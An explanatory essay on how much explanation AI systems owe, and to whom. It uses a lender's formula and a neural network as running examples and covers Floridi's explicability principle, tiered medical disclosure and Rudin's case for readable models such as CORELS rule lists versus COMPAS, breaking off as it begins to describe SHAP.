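# How Much Explanation AI Systems Need, and for Whom

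## What it means to explain an AI system

Explicability, a principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), requires that people can find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The principle matters most where organisations use AI to help make decisions about individuals, such as whether to give someone a loan, parole or a job interview. Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, without step-by-step rules from a programmer, and even the people who build them often cannot trace how a system reached a particular result. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how much explanation the principle demands in such cases, and who should receive it.

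The principle of explicability comes from a committee of twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee's report, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), compared six sets of AI principles published by other bodies, 47 principles in all. Four principles from medical ethics covered many of these: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (leaving people the power to decide) and justice. But all six sets also called for people to be able to understand how AI reaches its decisions and to hold someone to account for them, under names such as transparency, accountability and intelligibility. Medical ethics had no heading for this, so the committee added explicability as a fifth principle. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) restated the case.

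Their argument for adding the fifth principle starts from the relationship between doctor and patient. With AI, most people could be in either position, and the situation is already unequal because a small fraction of humanity builds systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. The other four principles also depend on the fifth. Nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without knowing something about what it does. A person who hands a decision to a system needs to know how it would act in their place. Anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for a bad outcome needs to know something about why it happened.

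In 2018 the committee asked for "some understanding" of why an outcome arose, and in 2019 Floridi and Cowls asked for "adequate understanding". Both phrases leave unclear how much understanding is enough. They were clearer about the audience, which includes patients, business customers and the person "on the street" as well as engineers and product designers. The committee also recommended that individuals be able to obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reaches socially significant decisions, and expected different industries to need different frameworks for this.

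### A lender's formula

An invented lender makes the two questions concrete. For every applicant it computes a score:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at the current address

The lender approves the loan at a score of 4 or more. One applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years. The score is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses.

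Here the formula is a full account of how the system turns any input into its output, and a person can grasp it. Anyone who can multiply can recompute the refusal and predict the decision on the next applicant. The formula also makes general facts easy to see. For example, a missed payment weighs as much as 1,500 euros of monthly income, or six years at one address.

But all this explains only how the system works. The formula doesn't show why a missed payment should deduct 3 points rather than 1, or who decided that years at an address should count at all. Someone at the lender picked those numbers, or picked the records from which a program calculated them. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, make the same point about technical methods of explanation in general. These methods can describe how a model arrives at a prediction, but they don't supply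 good reasons for it. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model, and people have to answer for such choices.

### From the formula to a network

Suppose the lender now replaces the formula with a neural network, a program made up of layers of small calculating units called "neurons". Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets the weights. The network processes example after example (here, past loans), and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the examples, but typically not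 the final values of the weights. To that extent, they do not decide how the system solves the problem.

Even a tiny network shows what the lender has lost. Give it the same three inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and a single output, and it has 10,400 weights. One neuron in the first layer might compute

0.31 × income − 1.07 × missed payments + 0.02 × years + 0.4

and pass on the result if it is above zero, or else pass on zero. For the applicant above, it passes on 0.145. Anyone with access to the network can check that sum. But 0.145 of what? The number corresponds to nothing on the loan form. It goes on to all 100 neurons of the second layer, and each of them gives it a different weight and mixes it with 99 other such numbers. Had the applicant missed two payments, the neuron would have passed on zero, and income would have had no influence through this neuron at all. So a missed payment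 no longer has a fixed price. What it costs depends on everything else in the application.

The number of weights also makes a model hard to understand. The largest models have trillions, and reading out the first trillion at one per second would take about 31,700 years. Zednik observes that developers usually have access to all these values, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. People call a network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other, even with the code in front of them.

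*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026, disputes one part of this picture, the idea that single neurons have no meaning a person can read. The standard evidence for that idea was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that a network short of neurons uses the same one for unrelated things. Cammarata, who wrote the essay and works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argues that they misread the evidence. The essay attributes the muddle in InceptionV1 largely to ordinary, mostly fixable flaws in its design and to weak tools for studying it. On this view, researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights.

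Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and others have doubted it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people so far understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The two sides may disagree less than their tone suggests, since labelling a neuron falls far short of explaining a network. One could loosely label the lender's neuron "earns enough and rarely misses a payment". Even with two hundred such labels, the loan officer still couldn't work out by hand why this applicant failed.

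### Secrecy, training and complexity

People also call systems black boxes for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of technical training, and by the way machine learning works at scale. The lender's old formula could have been opaque to the applicant for either of the first two reasons. If the lender keeps it as a trade secret, it is opaque to the applicant but not to the lender's own staff, and disclosure solves the problem. If the lender publishes it only as program code, an applicant who cannot read code needs a translation into plain words. Neither remedy helps much with the network, because an expert given all 10,400 weights would still not see why the applicant failed.

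Opacity therefore depends partly on who is looking. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the person's job. A bank teller entering applications has to know what belongs in the income field and which output to pass on, while an engineer repairing the system has to know what happens in between. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, likewise reject a simple division into opaque and transparent systems. They argue for a continuous range, where a system's place depends on what its audience already knows. Unlike the other obstacles, complexity can make a system opaque to everyone at once.

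A full account of the lender's network would have to hold for every possible applicant, be true to what the network computes, and be simple enough for a person to understand. The list of weights is complete and true, but nobody can understand it. A summary such as "the network favours high incomes and clean records" is easy to understand but will be wrong about some applicants. With only three inputs, the lender could at least draw up a table of the network's decisions for every plausible applicant, though the table would not show how the network reaches them. With thirty inputs of ten possible values each, the table would need 10³⁰ rows.

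Some researchers have tried to explain networks fully by taking them apart. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that for years, the team that studies the insides of models at the AI company Anthropic had the main long-term aim of breaking a network into components that people can interpret, then describing how those components together produce its behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved much of its effort to work that can be used sooner in safety. If Hilton's estimate is even roughly right, a full account of a leading model is a long way off.

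### Explanations that fall short of a full account

In practice, then, people who deal with large networks get partial explanations. These differ first in scope. An explanation of a system ("global" in the literature) describes how it behaves in general, and an explanation of an output ("local") gives the reason for one result. For the lender's formula, an explanation of the system might be that income counts in an applicant's favour and missed payments count heavily against. An explanation of the output would be that this applicant gained 5 points for income and 1 for time at the address, lost 3 for the missed payment and ended up 1 point short. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output. Without the missed payment, for example, the applicant would have scored 6 and got the loan.

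Partial explanations also differ in where they come from, and this difference matters more. The lender's formula is a readable model ("inherently interpretable" in the literature), so a person can follow its actual reasoning and read any explanation directly from it. Whether a model is readable depends as much on its size as on its type. A formula with 400 terms would be the same type of model as the lender's, but no loan officer could keep track of it. Sokol and Flach note that people can understand a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) but get lost in a large one, even though nothing in it is hidden.

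An after-the-fact ("post hoc") explanation comes from a second method applied to an opaque model. The lender might keep its network and use a separate program to explain its output. One common method makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The loan officer then reads the formula, which may well show that the missed payment counted most against the applicant.

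The loan officer is now reading a description of the network, and that description can be wrong. A simple formula that fits applicants with one missed payment may be wrong for applicants with two, because some neurons output zero for them and income counts differently. Sokol and Flach warn that after-the-fact methods can produce explanations that are unfaithful to the model, and that producing a faithful one requires careful choices for each use. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system without good grounds if its explanation looks more rigorous and complete than it is.

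### Five roles

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, distinguishes five roles among those who need an AI system explained, and also uses a loan as the example. The developer designs, builds and tests the system. The decision-maker, here the loan officer, uses its output to decide about someone. The managing organisation, here the bank, chooses to adopt the system, tells the developers what it should do and supervises its use. The affected person is the applicant. The regulator sets standards for such systems and steps in where necessary. Other writers distinguish more roles. McDermid and colleagues list insurers, accident investigators and courts separately, and Zednik separates the applicant from the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the system.

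Cheon prefers to speak of roles because one person can hold several. The head of a technology firm who helps write a hiring program, adopts it for the firm and then uses it to pick staff is the developer, the managing organisation and the decision-maker. Someone who chooses a film from automatic recommendations is both the decision-maker and the affected person. In medicine, a doctor may use a system's output to propose a treatment that the patient then accepts or refuses, so they share the decision.

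Cheon notes that Floridi and his co-authors did not settle how binding the principle is. Cheon reads it as a duty that something more important can override, as greater accuracy might in a medical diagnosis. That reading does not settle what fulfils the duty. When the lender used its formula, it could have shown the full account to people in all five roles. With a large network, it cannot show that account to any of them. The positions differ on what, if anything, the lender owes each of them instead before it may use the network to refuse someone a loan.

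## The view that explanation comes in degrees

One answer is that the lender owes a different explanation to people in each of the five roles, and a fuller one when more is at stake. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took this view in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The group wanted organisations to be open about their systems' abilities and purposes, and to explain decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. But it wrote that the degree of explicability needed is "highly dependent on the context and the severity of the consequences" if an output is wrong. Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) quote this passage in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* and develop the idea for hospitals.

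People who hold this view think a full account is one of many possible explanations, and rarely the one someone needs. A patient, a radiologist and an engineer each need to know only what their own role requires, though that is hard to specify.

### Explainable to whom, and in what respect

*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) puts the idea into a definition, which arc42, an online catalogue of software qualities, reproduces. A system is explainable with respect to some aspect of it, to some addressee, in some context, if and only if some explainer can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context. On this definition, anyone who calls a system explainable has to specify which aspect, to whom and in what context.

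A black box can therefore be explainable. A loan officer can explain to an applicant what data the lender's network uses by telling her that it takes three numbers from her form. The way its 200 neurons combine those numbers may not be explainable to anyone. The explainer can be a person, a leaflet or another program. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a smart-home app that tells a resident why the coffee machine did not make the coffee.

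A true statement, such as the list of weights, can also fail as an explanation, because success depends on what the addressee understands from it. Context matters too, because people have limited time. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which deals with robots in places such as nuclear sites, warns that too much detail can delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment. A shorter explanation is better in such cases. Yet the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that definitions in the field still tend to refer to "the user" or "the human", as if everyone needed the same thing.

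One weakness of the definition is that it treats understanding as something a person either has or lacks. Leue and colleagues prefer to call an explanation a piece of information that *contributes* to understanding, and they add a fourth blank for the goal of the explanation. A maintenance worker trying to repair the coffee machine and an owner deciding whether to trust it may ask about the same fault and need different answers. Leue and colleagues also propose making correctness part of the definition, which would rule out an explanation that satisfies its addressee but is wrong.

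Even with this amendment, the definition only specifies when a system is explainable. Whether the lender has a duty to make the system explainable, and in which respects, is a separate ethical question. Ursin and colleagues try to answer that question for one setting, where a physician asks a patient to consent to a procedure that involves AI.

### Four levels in a hospital

Some writers insist that medical AI must give reasons a physician can follow, while others care more about whether its results are accurate. Ursin and colleagues try to mediate between them by asking what a patient has to know to give informed consent. They draw on German law, which requires a physician to tell the patient, in terms the patient can understand, about the nature, risks and prospects of a procedure and about the alternatives. AI creates four obstacles to this, and Ursin and colleagues match each with a level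 of explicability.

| Level | Question | Obstacle it removes | Duty it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Was AI used? | The patient does not know that AI played a part | Not to deceive the patient |
| 2. Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | The patient does not know how such systems learn and classify | To tell the patient about the general risks of AI |
| 3. Interpretability | How does this system work? | People do not know this system's data, rules and limits | To identify its risks for this patient and for groups of patients |
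| 4. Explainability | Why did it give this output? | People cannot see what led from the input to the output | To be ready to challenge or defend the decision |

Other writers use the last three names in different senses, so it is safer to refer to the levels by number. In the terms used so far, the third level requires an explanation of the system, and the fourth requires an explanation of an output.

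Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray, and a program marks it as showing probable lung cancer. The first level of explanation, telling the patient that AI was used, can fail in two ways. The physician may not realise that the software contains AI and may take it for an ordinary image archive. Or the physician may know but keep quiet, worrying that the patient will be irrationally afraid of it. Ursin and colleagues consider it deception to let a patient believe that human judgment alone produced the diagnosis.

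At the second level, the physician explains that such programs learn from large numbers of labelled images, that the images may be a skewed sample, and that people tend to favour a machine's output over their own judgment. This may be enough for a patient who is moderately interested in the technology, as long as the physician sees no reason to think the patient is at special risk.

The third level includes finding out whether a patient is at special risk. In early 2023 the American College of Radiology listed 209 commercially available AI systems for radiology, so a physician should be able to say why the hospital uses this one. A program that detects only 15 diseases is no use for broad screening if the patient has a different one. A program trained only on images of white men may do badly on everyone else. The physician has to look for such limits and then tell the patients they affect.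 To contest a diagnosis, a patient also needs to know what data about her the program used, how its makers chose and labelled the training images, how accurate it was in tests, and that the physician is responsible for the final diagnosis.

The definition of the third level can demand more than the duties attached to it. Ursin and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a person can predict a model's output by comprehending its inner workings. Taken to its limit, that would require a full account of the model. But nearly everything they ask the physician to find out and pass on is about the system's data, testing and limits, and none of that requires anyone to follow the inner workings. A hospital using a large neural network could meet this more modest requirement, but could not give a full account.

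At the fourth level, the physician and the patient want different things from the answer. The physician needs grounds for ordering a biopsy or an operation, and may have to defend the choice to a colleague who disagrees with the program. The patient wants to understand her illness, and perhaps to change how she lives or find the resolve to stick to a treatment. A heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that counted most towards the output, lets a radiologist check whether the program responded to the suspicious shadow or to something irrelevant, but it would mean little to most patients. Even physicians may want a written explanation with it. In one study that Ursin and colleagues describe, a program wrote short reports on hip fractures, and physicians rated the text alone at 7.0 out of 10, heat maps alone at 4.4 and the two together at 8.8. These ratings measure what the physicians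 liked, not whether anyone diagnosed fractures better.

Heat maps are after-the-fact explanations, and Ursin and colleagues accept them as a way to reach the fourth level. A black box with a good enough heat map could therefore pass all four levels, which critics who demand readable models for serious decisions will not accept. Ursin and colleagues also describe a readable alternative, a program that finds the stored images most similar to the new one and gives it the most common diagnosis among them. The radiologist can look at those images to see the reason for the verdict, but Ursin and colleagues report that such models are less accurate than deep networks.

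### Wishes and stakes

The first of two rules for how far down the table a physician should go is to follow the patient's needs and wishes. Patients have a right to know and also a right not to know, but the second applies only if they claim it, so the physician must ask how much they want to hear. Asking this about the AI reveals that AI was used. For this reason, and because physicians have a duty not to deceive, Ursin and colleagues hold that patients are always owed the first level but not always the other three.

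Under the second rule, the physician should offer more levels for treatments that are more invasive, harder to reverse and more threatening to the patient's quality of life. Suspected lung cancer can lead to surgery or chemotherapy, so the physician should offer all four levels. The paper's example at the other extreme is a program that estimates a person's age from an X-ray, for which disclosure is enough.

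The two rules can conflict, as when a patient facing major surgery does not want to hear about software. The paper does not rank them, but its German summary suggests that the stakes should determine how much physicians explain unprompted, and that the patient can then take less or ask for more. Because time spent on one patient leaves less for others, physicians have no duty to provide more detail beyond some point, though doing so is kind.

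The age example shows a difficulty with the second rule. Taking the X-ray does little harm, and an estimate of age may matter little in a clinic. But the same estimate would matter a great deal if an authority used it to decide whether a young migrant counts as a minor. The stakes depend on how people use the output, so the EU group's wording, which refers to the consequences of an error, works better than a test of how invasive the procedure is.

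Although only disclosure is always owed, Ursin and colleagues want physicians to be able to offer the other three levels whenever a patient asks or the stakes require it. A hospital that bought a program for which nobody could supply the third and fourth levels would fail this requirement, even if no patient ever asked.

### Costs, questions and aims

Outside medicine, there is often no consultation in which to ask the affected person what she wants to know. *Identifier le "bon" niveau d'explicabilité pour une situation donnée* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure that an organisation can carry out in advance. The organisation first establishes who will receive the explanation, how much expertise and time they have, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system can work at all without explanations. It then lists the available technical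 tools. Finally, it chooses what to provide, such as a kind of user manual for the whole system, or a screen on which an applicant can change her details and see how the result changes.

In the last step, Beaudouin and colleagues consider an explanation worth giving only if its benefits to society outweigh its drawbacks. Explanations cost money to design, because one solution rarely suits several uses. They may also require a less accurate model. Keeping a log of every decision can conflict with data-protection rules that call for deleting it early, and publishing code can reveal trade secrets. Explaining why a service recommended a song brings little benefit, but explaining after a crash what a self-driving car's image recognition did could bring a lot.

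In the medical scheme of Ursin and colleagues, a patient's wish to know is in itself a reason to explain, grounded in respect for her autonomy. A cost-benefit calculation instead counts meeting that wish as one benefit among others, which high enough costs can outweigh. Unless the law sets a minimum, the calculation does not guarantee the applicant even the first level of explanation.

Zednik starts from the questions that people in each role ask about a system: what it does, why it does that, how it does it, and where in the hardware it does it. The questions come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who used them to sort explanations of how brains see. Bank tellers ask what, and engineers ask how and where. The loan officer, the applicant and the regulator mostly ask why, by which Zednik means what the system's behaviour corresponds to in the outside world. The officer has to know that an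 output of 0.794 stands for a high risk of default, and the regulator has to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with that risk.

Zednik argues that people must look at the world to answer these why-questions, and need not look inside the system. He illustrates this with a well-known and probably invented story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. An officer about to open fire needs to know this, and would gain nothing from a list of weights. The officer therefore needs a different explanation from the engineer, and shortening the engineer's explanation would not provide it.

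In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues ask what people want explanations for. They collected 29 aims from more than 100 publications and matched them to roles much like Cheon's five. For example, decision-makers want to know when to trust a system, and affected people want it to be fair. On their account, an explanation succeeds if it produces the understanding that serves the aim. Most of the publications asserted that explanations would help without testing it.

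More explanation does not always serve the aims people have for it. Explaining a system can reveal that it is unfair without making it fairer. A loan officer who learns where the system fails may rightly trust it less. Aims can also conflict. If the lender tells applicants that years at their current address count in their favour, some will exaggerate how long they have lived there. Langer and colleagues describe the same problem with personnel tests, which stop working once candidates know how to game them. They conclude that some demands for explanation are not justified.

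They add that how much explanation people need also depends on what is at stake, which can be money, a relationship, or a moral or legal right, and on how things turned out. People ask for reasons mainly when a decision goes against them, and in one experiment that Langer and colleagues cite, explanations changed how fair people thought an outcome was only when they hadn't expected it. The lender might then reasonably prepare a fuller explanation for the applicants it refuses than for those it accepts.

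### One scale or several

Several proposals place explanation on a single scale. The engineering standard IEEE P7001 has a scale from 0 to 5 for end users. It starts with no transparency and rises through general information and answers to "why?" and "what if?" to explanations that continually adapt to the user. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) also has six levels, based on how far a system can detect when its behaviour needs explaining and then explain it unprompted. The upper levels exist only as concepts and partial prototypes. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes coarse explanations that anyone can follow, finer ones for experts in a field such as medicine, and the finest, which describe the model's internals.

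Ursin and colleagues call their levels consecutive steps and draw them as an iceberg that the patient descends from the tip. But they concede that patients may want any combination. A patient who knows a lot about computers but little about medicine may skip the second level, ask about this particular system out of curiosity, and not care why it gave its output. Another who knows medicine well but hardly anything about computers may want only the reasons for her diagnosis and decline the second and third levels. If patients can have the fourth level without the second, the levels are more like separate options than consecutive steps.

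The technical methods also differ in the level of explanation they provide. According to the paper, heat maps and counterfactual explanations help only with the fourth level. They can show why a program flagged one X-ray, but not how it treats X-rays in general.

In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) reject a single scale. They object that standards such as P7001 leave out too much and that an earlier proposal reduced each system to one number from 1 to 7. Their scoresheet separately records whether explanations reflect the system's real reasons, whether information is available on how the system works and how well it performs, which kinds of question the system can answer about a single case, and whether it answers them automatically.

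Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems, and the results are hard to rank. ChatGPT, which they asked for things to do on a city trip, answered a wide range of questions about its suggestions, but they found no information on whether its answers matched the real reasons. A program that generates medical scans came with good information on how it works and how well, but could provide only a confidence figure for an individual image. A service robot kept a reliable record of what it did and why, but its developers had to piece together each explanation from that record by hand. A tourist, a hospital and an accident investigator would have good reason to disagree about which of the three is the most explainable. So far only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, so nobody knows whether other people would fill it in the same way.

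The entry for real reasons is the strongest argument against the idea of a ladder. On Ursin's levels or the P7001 scale, a system that answers "why?" ranks above one that offers only general information. But Winikoff and colleagues point out that made-up answers can leave people worse off than no explanation.

The view can still hold even if explanations can't be placed on a single scale. One system is better explained than another if its explanation is at least as good in every respect and better in one, although in many pairs neither system will be better explained. Higher stakes can still raise what is required, sometimes by adding a kind of explanation and sometimes by demanding better evidence that the existing one is true. The central claim is that people in different roles can each have enough explanation without a full account. That claim never depended on ranking all explanations,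 so "degrees" is a loose name for the view.

### Who decides how much is enough

A more practical worry is that "it depends" will become an excuse. The lender knows the system, pays for the explanations and may prefer that refused applicants ask no further questions. If it also judges how much explanation the context requires, it will be tempted to decide on little. The EU group's guidelines did little to prevent this. As Winikoff and colleagues note, the checklist that followed them has just two questions on explanation: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it keeps asking users if they understand them. A lender could answer yes to both by pointing to a single page written for its loan officers.

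One reply is to set a minimum that no context can lower. In Ursin's scheme, that minimum is disclosing that AI was used, but this works better in a hospital than at a bank. A patient who learns nothing more about the AI has still heard about her diagnosis, the risks and the alternatives, and can question a physician who is responsible for the result. A loan applicant told only that the bank used AI in refusing her learns almost nothing she can use. Lending would therefore need a higher minimum, and the medical argument does not establish how high.

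Another reply is to set the requirements before anyone has a particular loan refusal to defend. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could use the scoresheet to specify what a loan system must be able to explain before anyone builds it, and that a regulator might do the same for a whole sector. The bank or regulator would start by listing the people concerned and their goals, which would make it harder to forget the applicants.

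*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) proposes a single explanation with several linked layers, which would spare the explainer some of these choices. Developers would not need to make a separate explanation for each audience, because each person could open the layers they need. For a program that identifies wildlife, the first layer might be a heat map of the parts of a photograph that led to the label "gorilla". A second would mark which of those parts are recognisable features of a gorilla, and a third would contain photographs showing that the program does not mistake people for gorillas. Because the layers refer to one another, an outsider could check the simple version against the technical one. Someone would still have to decide what goes into the layers, and the paper does not test the proposal on real users.

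### Understanding as ability

All these schemes aim at understanding, but an organisation that wants to explain little can always claim that its audience understood. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose measuring understanding by what it enables a person to do. They distinguish six groups of abilities, which apply to the lender as follows.

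- **Recognising:** the applicant can tell that an output means refusal.
- **Assessing:** she can tell when an output is unreasonable, for instance because it depends on where she was born.
- **Predicting:** she can roughly anticipate what the system will do with another application.
- **Intervening:** she can change her application so that it succeeds, or an engineer can change the system.
- **Explaining:** a person can say what caused an output or how the parts of the system work together, partially or completely.
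- **Designing:** a person can specify which parts a system needs and how they must fit together to meet given requirements.

Training a network does not count as designing it in this sense, so the lender's own engineers may lack the last ability. Speith and colleagues arrange the six abilities in a pyramid because the later ones tend to be harder, but they allow that someone can have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, an engineer might be able to explain exactly how a system produced a medical output but not assess whether the output makes medical sense. An explanation should produce whichever ability its purpose requires, even if that is not the highest one.

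A hiring example shows how this replaces "enough understanding" with specific abilities. A company uses AI to rank applicants and rejects a woman named April. To find out whether the company treated her fairly, she must be able to assess whether characteristics such as her sex influenced the ranking. Sam, an outside auditor, has to judge whether the system is fair overall, so he must also be able to predict whether it will stay fair with future applicants. If the system turns out to be unfair, a developer must be able to intervene. All three care about fairness, but each needs a different ability. If April instead wants to improve her chances next time, she needs to be able to intervene on her own application. A counterfactual explanation that names a skill she could acquire would help her do so.

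Abilities can be tested, which makes it harder to pass off a poor explanation as a good one. The lender could give its explanation to one group of people and withhold it from another, then show both groups ten new applications and ask which the network will accept. If the first group did no better, the explanation did not teach them to predict, even if they liked it. Speith and colleagues rule out people's own reports of how well they understand as evidence, because an explainer with something to hide can give people a false sense of understanding. By that standard, the physicians' ratings of hip-fracture reports are not evidence of understanding.

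Philosophers have objected that ability and understanding are different. Someone may understand a system but lack the words to explain it, while someone else may recite an explanation without grasping it or predict an output by luck. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture all of understanding. They claim only that abilities are a useful measure of it, and that a careful tester can detect recitation and luck by asking for the explanation in other words or for predictions about many altered cases. This seems a fair answer because the explanation has a practical purpose. An applicant gains little from understanding her refusal if that understanding doesn't help her do anything about it.

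Krishnan, another philosopher, raises the more radical question of why, if the real aim is fairness or safety, we don't pursue it directly and stop arguing over what understanding is. Speith and colleagues reply that different aims often require the same abilities, so it is useful to study those abilities separately. They add that even if a system meets every technical standard of fairness, people still need some way to know that it does. This second point is stronger, because April cannot use a fair procedure to settle her suspicion if she cannot tell that it was fair.

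The lender still has to decide which of the abilities its applicants should have, and how many of the ten predictions they should get right. That depends on what an applicant is entitled to do after a refusal. If she may only go to another lender, it is enough for her to recognise that she has been refused. If she may contest the refusal, she has to be able to assess the grounds for it, and the lender has to give her information good enough to show when those grounds are bad.

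## The view that serious decisions need models people can read

Suppose a loan applicant may contest her refusal, and the lender explains to her afterward what its network did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the lender should refuse people loans only with a model that people can read. On this view, schemes that match explanations to audiences begin too late, because they start from a black box and address only how much of it to explain.

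The meaning of "readable" varies by field. For Rudin, a readable model is roughly one whose makers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. For data in tables, such as loan applications, this usually means a short model, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the lender's network for every possible applicant, the lender could replace the network with the imitation, which people can read. So as long as the lender still needs the network, the imitation must differ from it for some applicants. If the two agree 90% of the time, about 100 of every 1,000 refused applicants receive an explanation that does not fit their case, and none of the 1,000 can tell whether theirs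 is one of them. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot trust the network either. A readable model needs no imitation because people can see how it reaches its decisions.

An imitation can also match the outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be such a program. If so, a judge who read "high risk because he is black" would have a false account of how the score was calculated.

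Other explanations are true but leave out too much. In one of Rudin's illustrations, a heat map marks the parts of a photograph that led a network to label it a Siberian husky. The heat map for the label "transverse flute" looks almost the same for the same photograph. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

### Three rules and 130 questions

Rudin sets COMPAS, which needs answers to more than 130 questions, against this complete model:

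1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

No expert wrote these rules. They come from CORELS, a program that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

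share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005, a further rule has to correct at least half a percent of the training cases to earn its place. The program also proves that no other list built from the same stock of conditions would do better on the training data.

Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They split the records into ten parts and built ten lists, each from nine parts and tested on the remaining one. The lists were nearly identical to the one above, though most had 21 to 22 in the second rule. On average, they were right 66.5% of the time about whether someone would face a new charge within two years. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting its medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge. Results varied by almost two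 points from one test to the next, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Neither figure is impressive, since 54% of these people faced no new charge and always predicting no charge would have been right that often.

The short list has practical advantages that accuracy figures don't measure. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-question forms will contain an error, and Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. Both COMPAS and the rule list leave out how serious the current crime is, but anyone can see that omission in the rule list. Judges are supposed to allow for the seriousness of the crime themselves, and Rudin suspects that many who use COMPAS don't know they have to.

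Readers can also see that the list is harsh, since it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. Someone who finds that unacceptable can object and look for an alternative. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS produced a two-rule list with comparable accuracy. The lists were still unfair despite being readable. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones. But with the lists, the likely cause is visible, because the rules use age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

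The comparison is a limited argument against neural networks. According to Rudin, COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The case shows most directly that courts accept secrecy and get no extra accuracy in return. Stronger evidence on complexity comes from Angelino and colleagues, who also ran several standard machine-learning methods on the same records, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

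### How LIME and SHAP work

Two methods dominate after-the-fact explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method sketched earlier, which fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for many altered copies of an application. It gives every copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original. Then it looks for a formula with only a few terms that makes this sum as small as possible:

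sum over all copies of: weight × (network's output − formula's output)²

The numbers in front of the formula's terms are the explanation. Someone has to decide how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar and how many terms the formula may have, and these choices can change the explanation. A narrow neighbourhood around an applicant with one missed payment contains mostly people like her, while a wide one also includes people with two missed payments, for whom income counts differently. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for making these choices by rule of thumb.

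Their own method, SHAP, divides an output among the input features using a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a network looks at only two features and gives each applicant a percentage chance of repaying:

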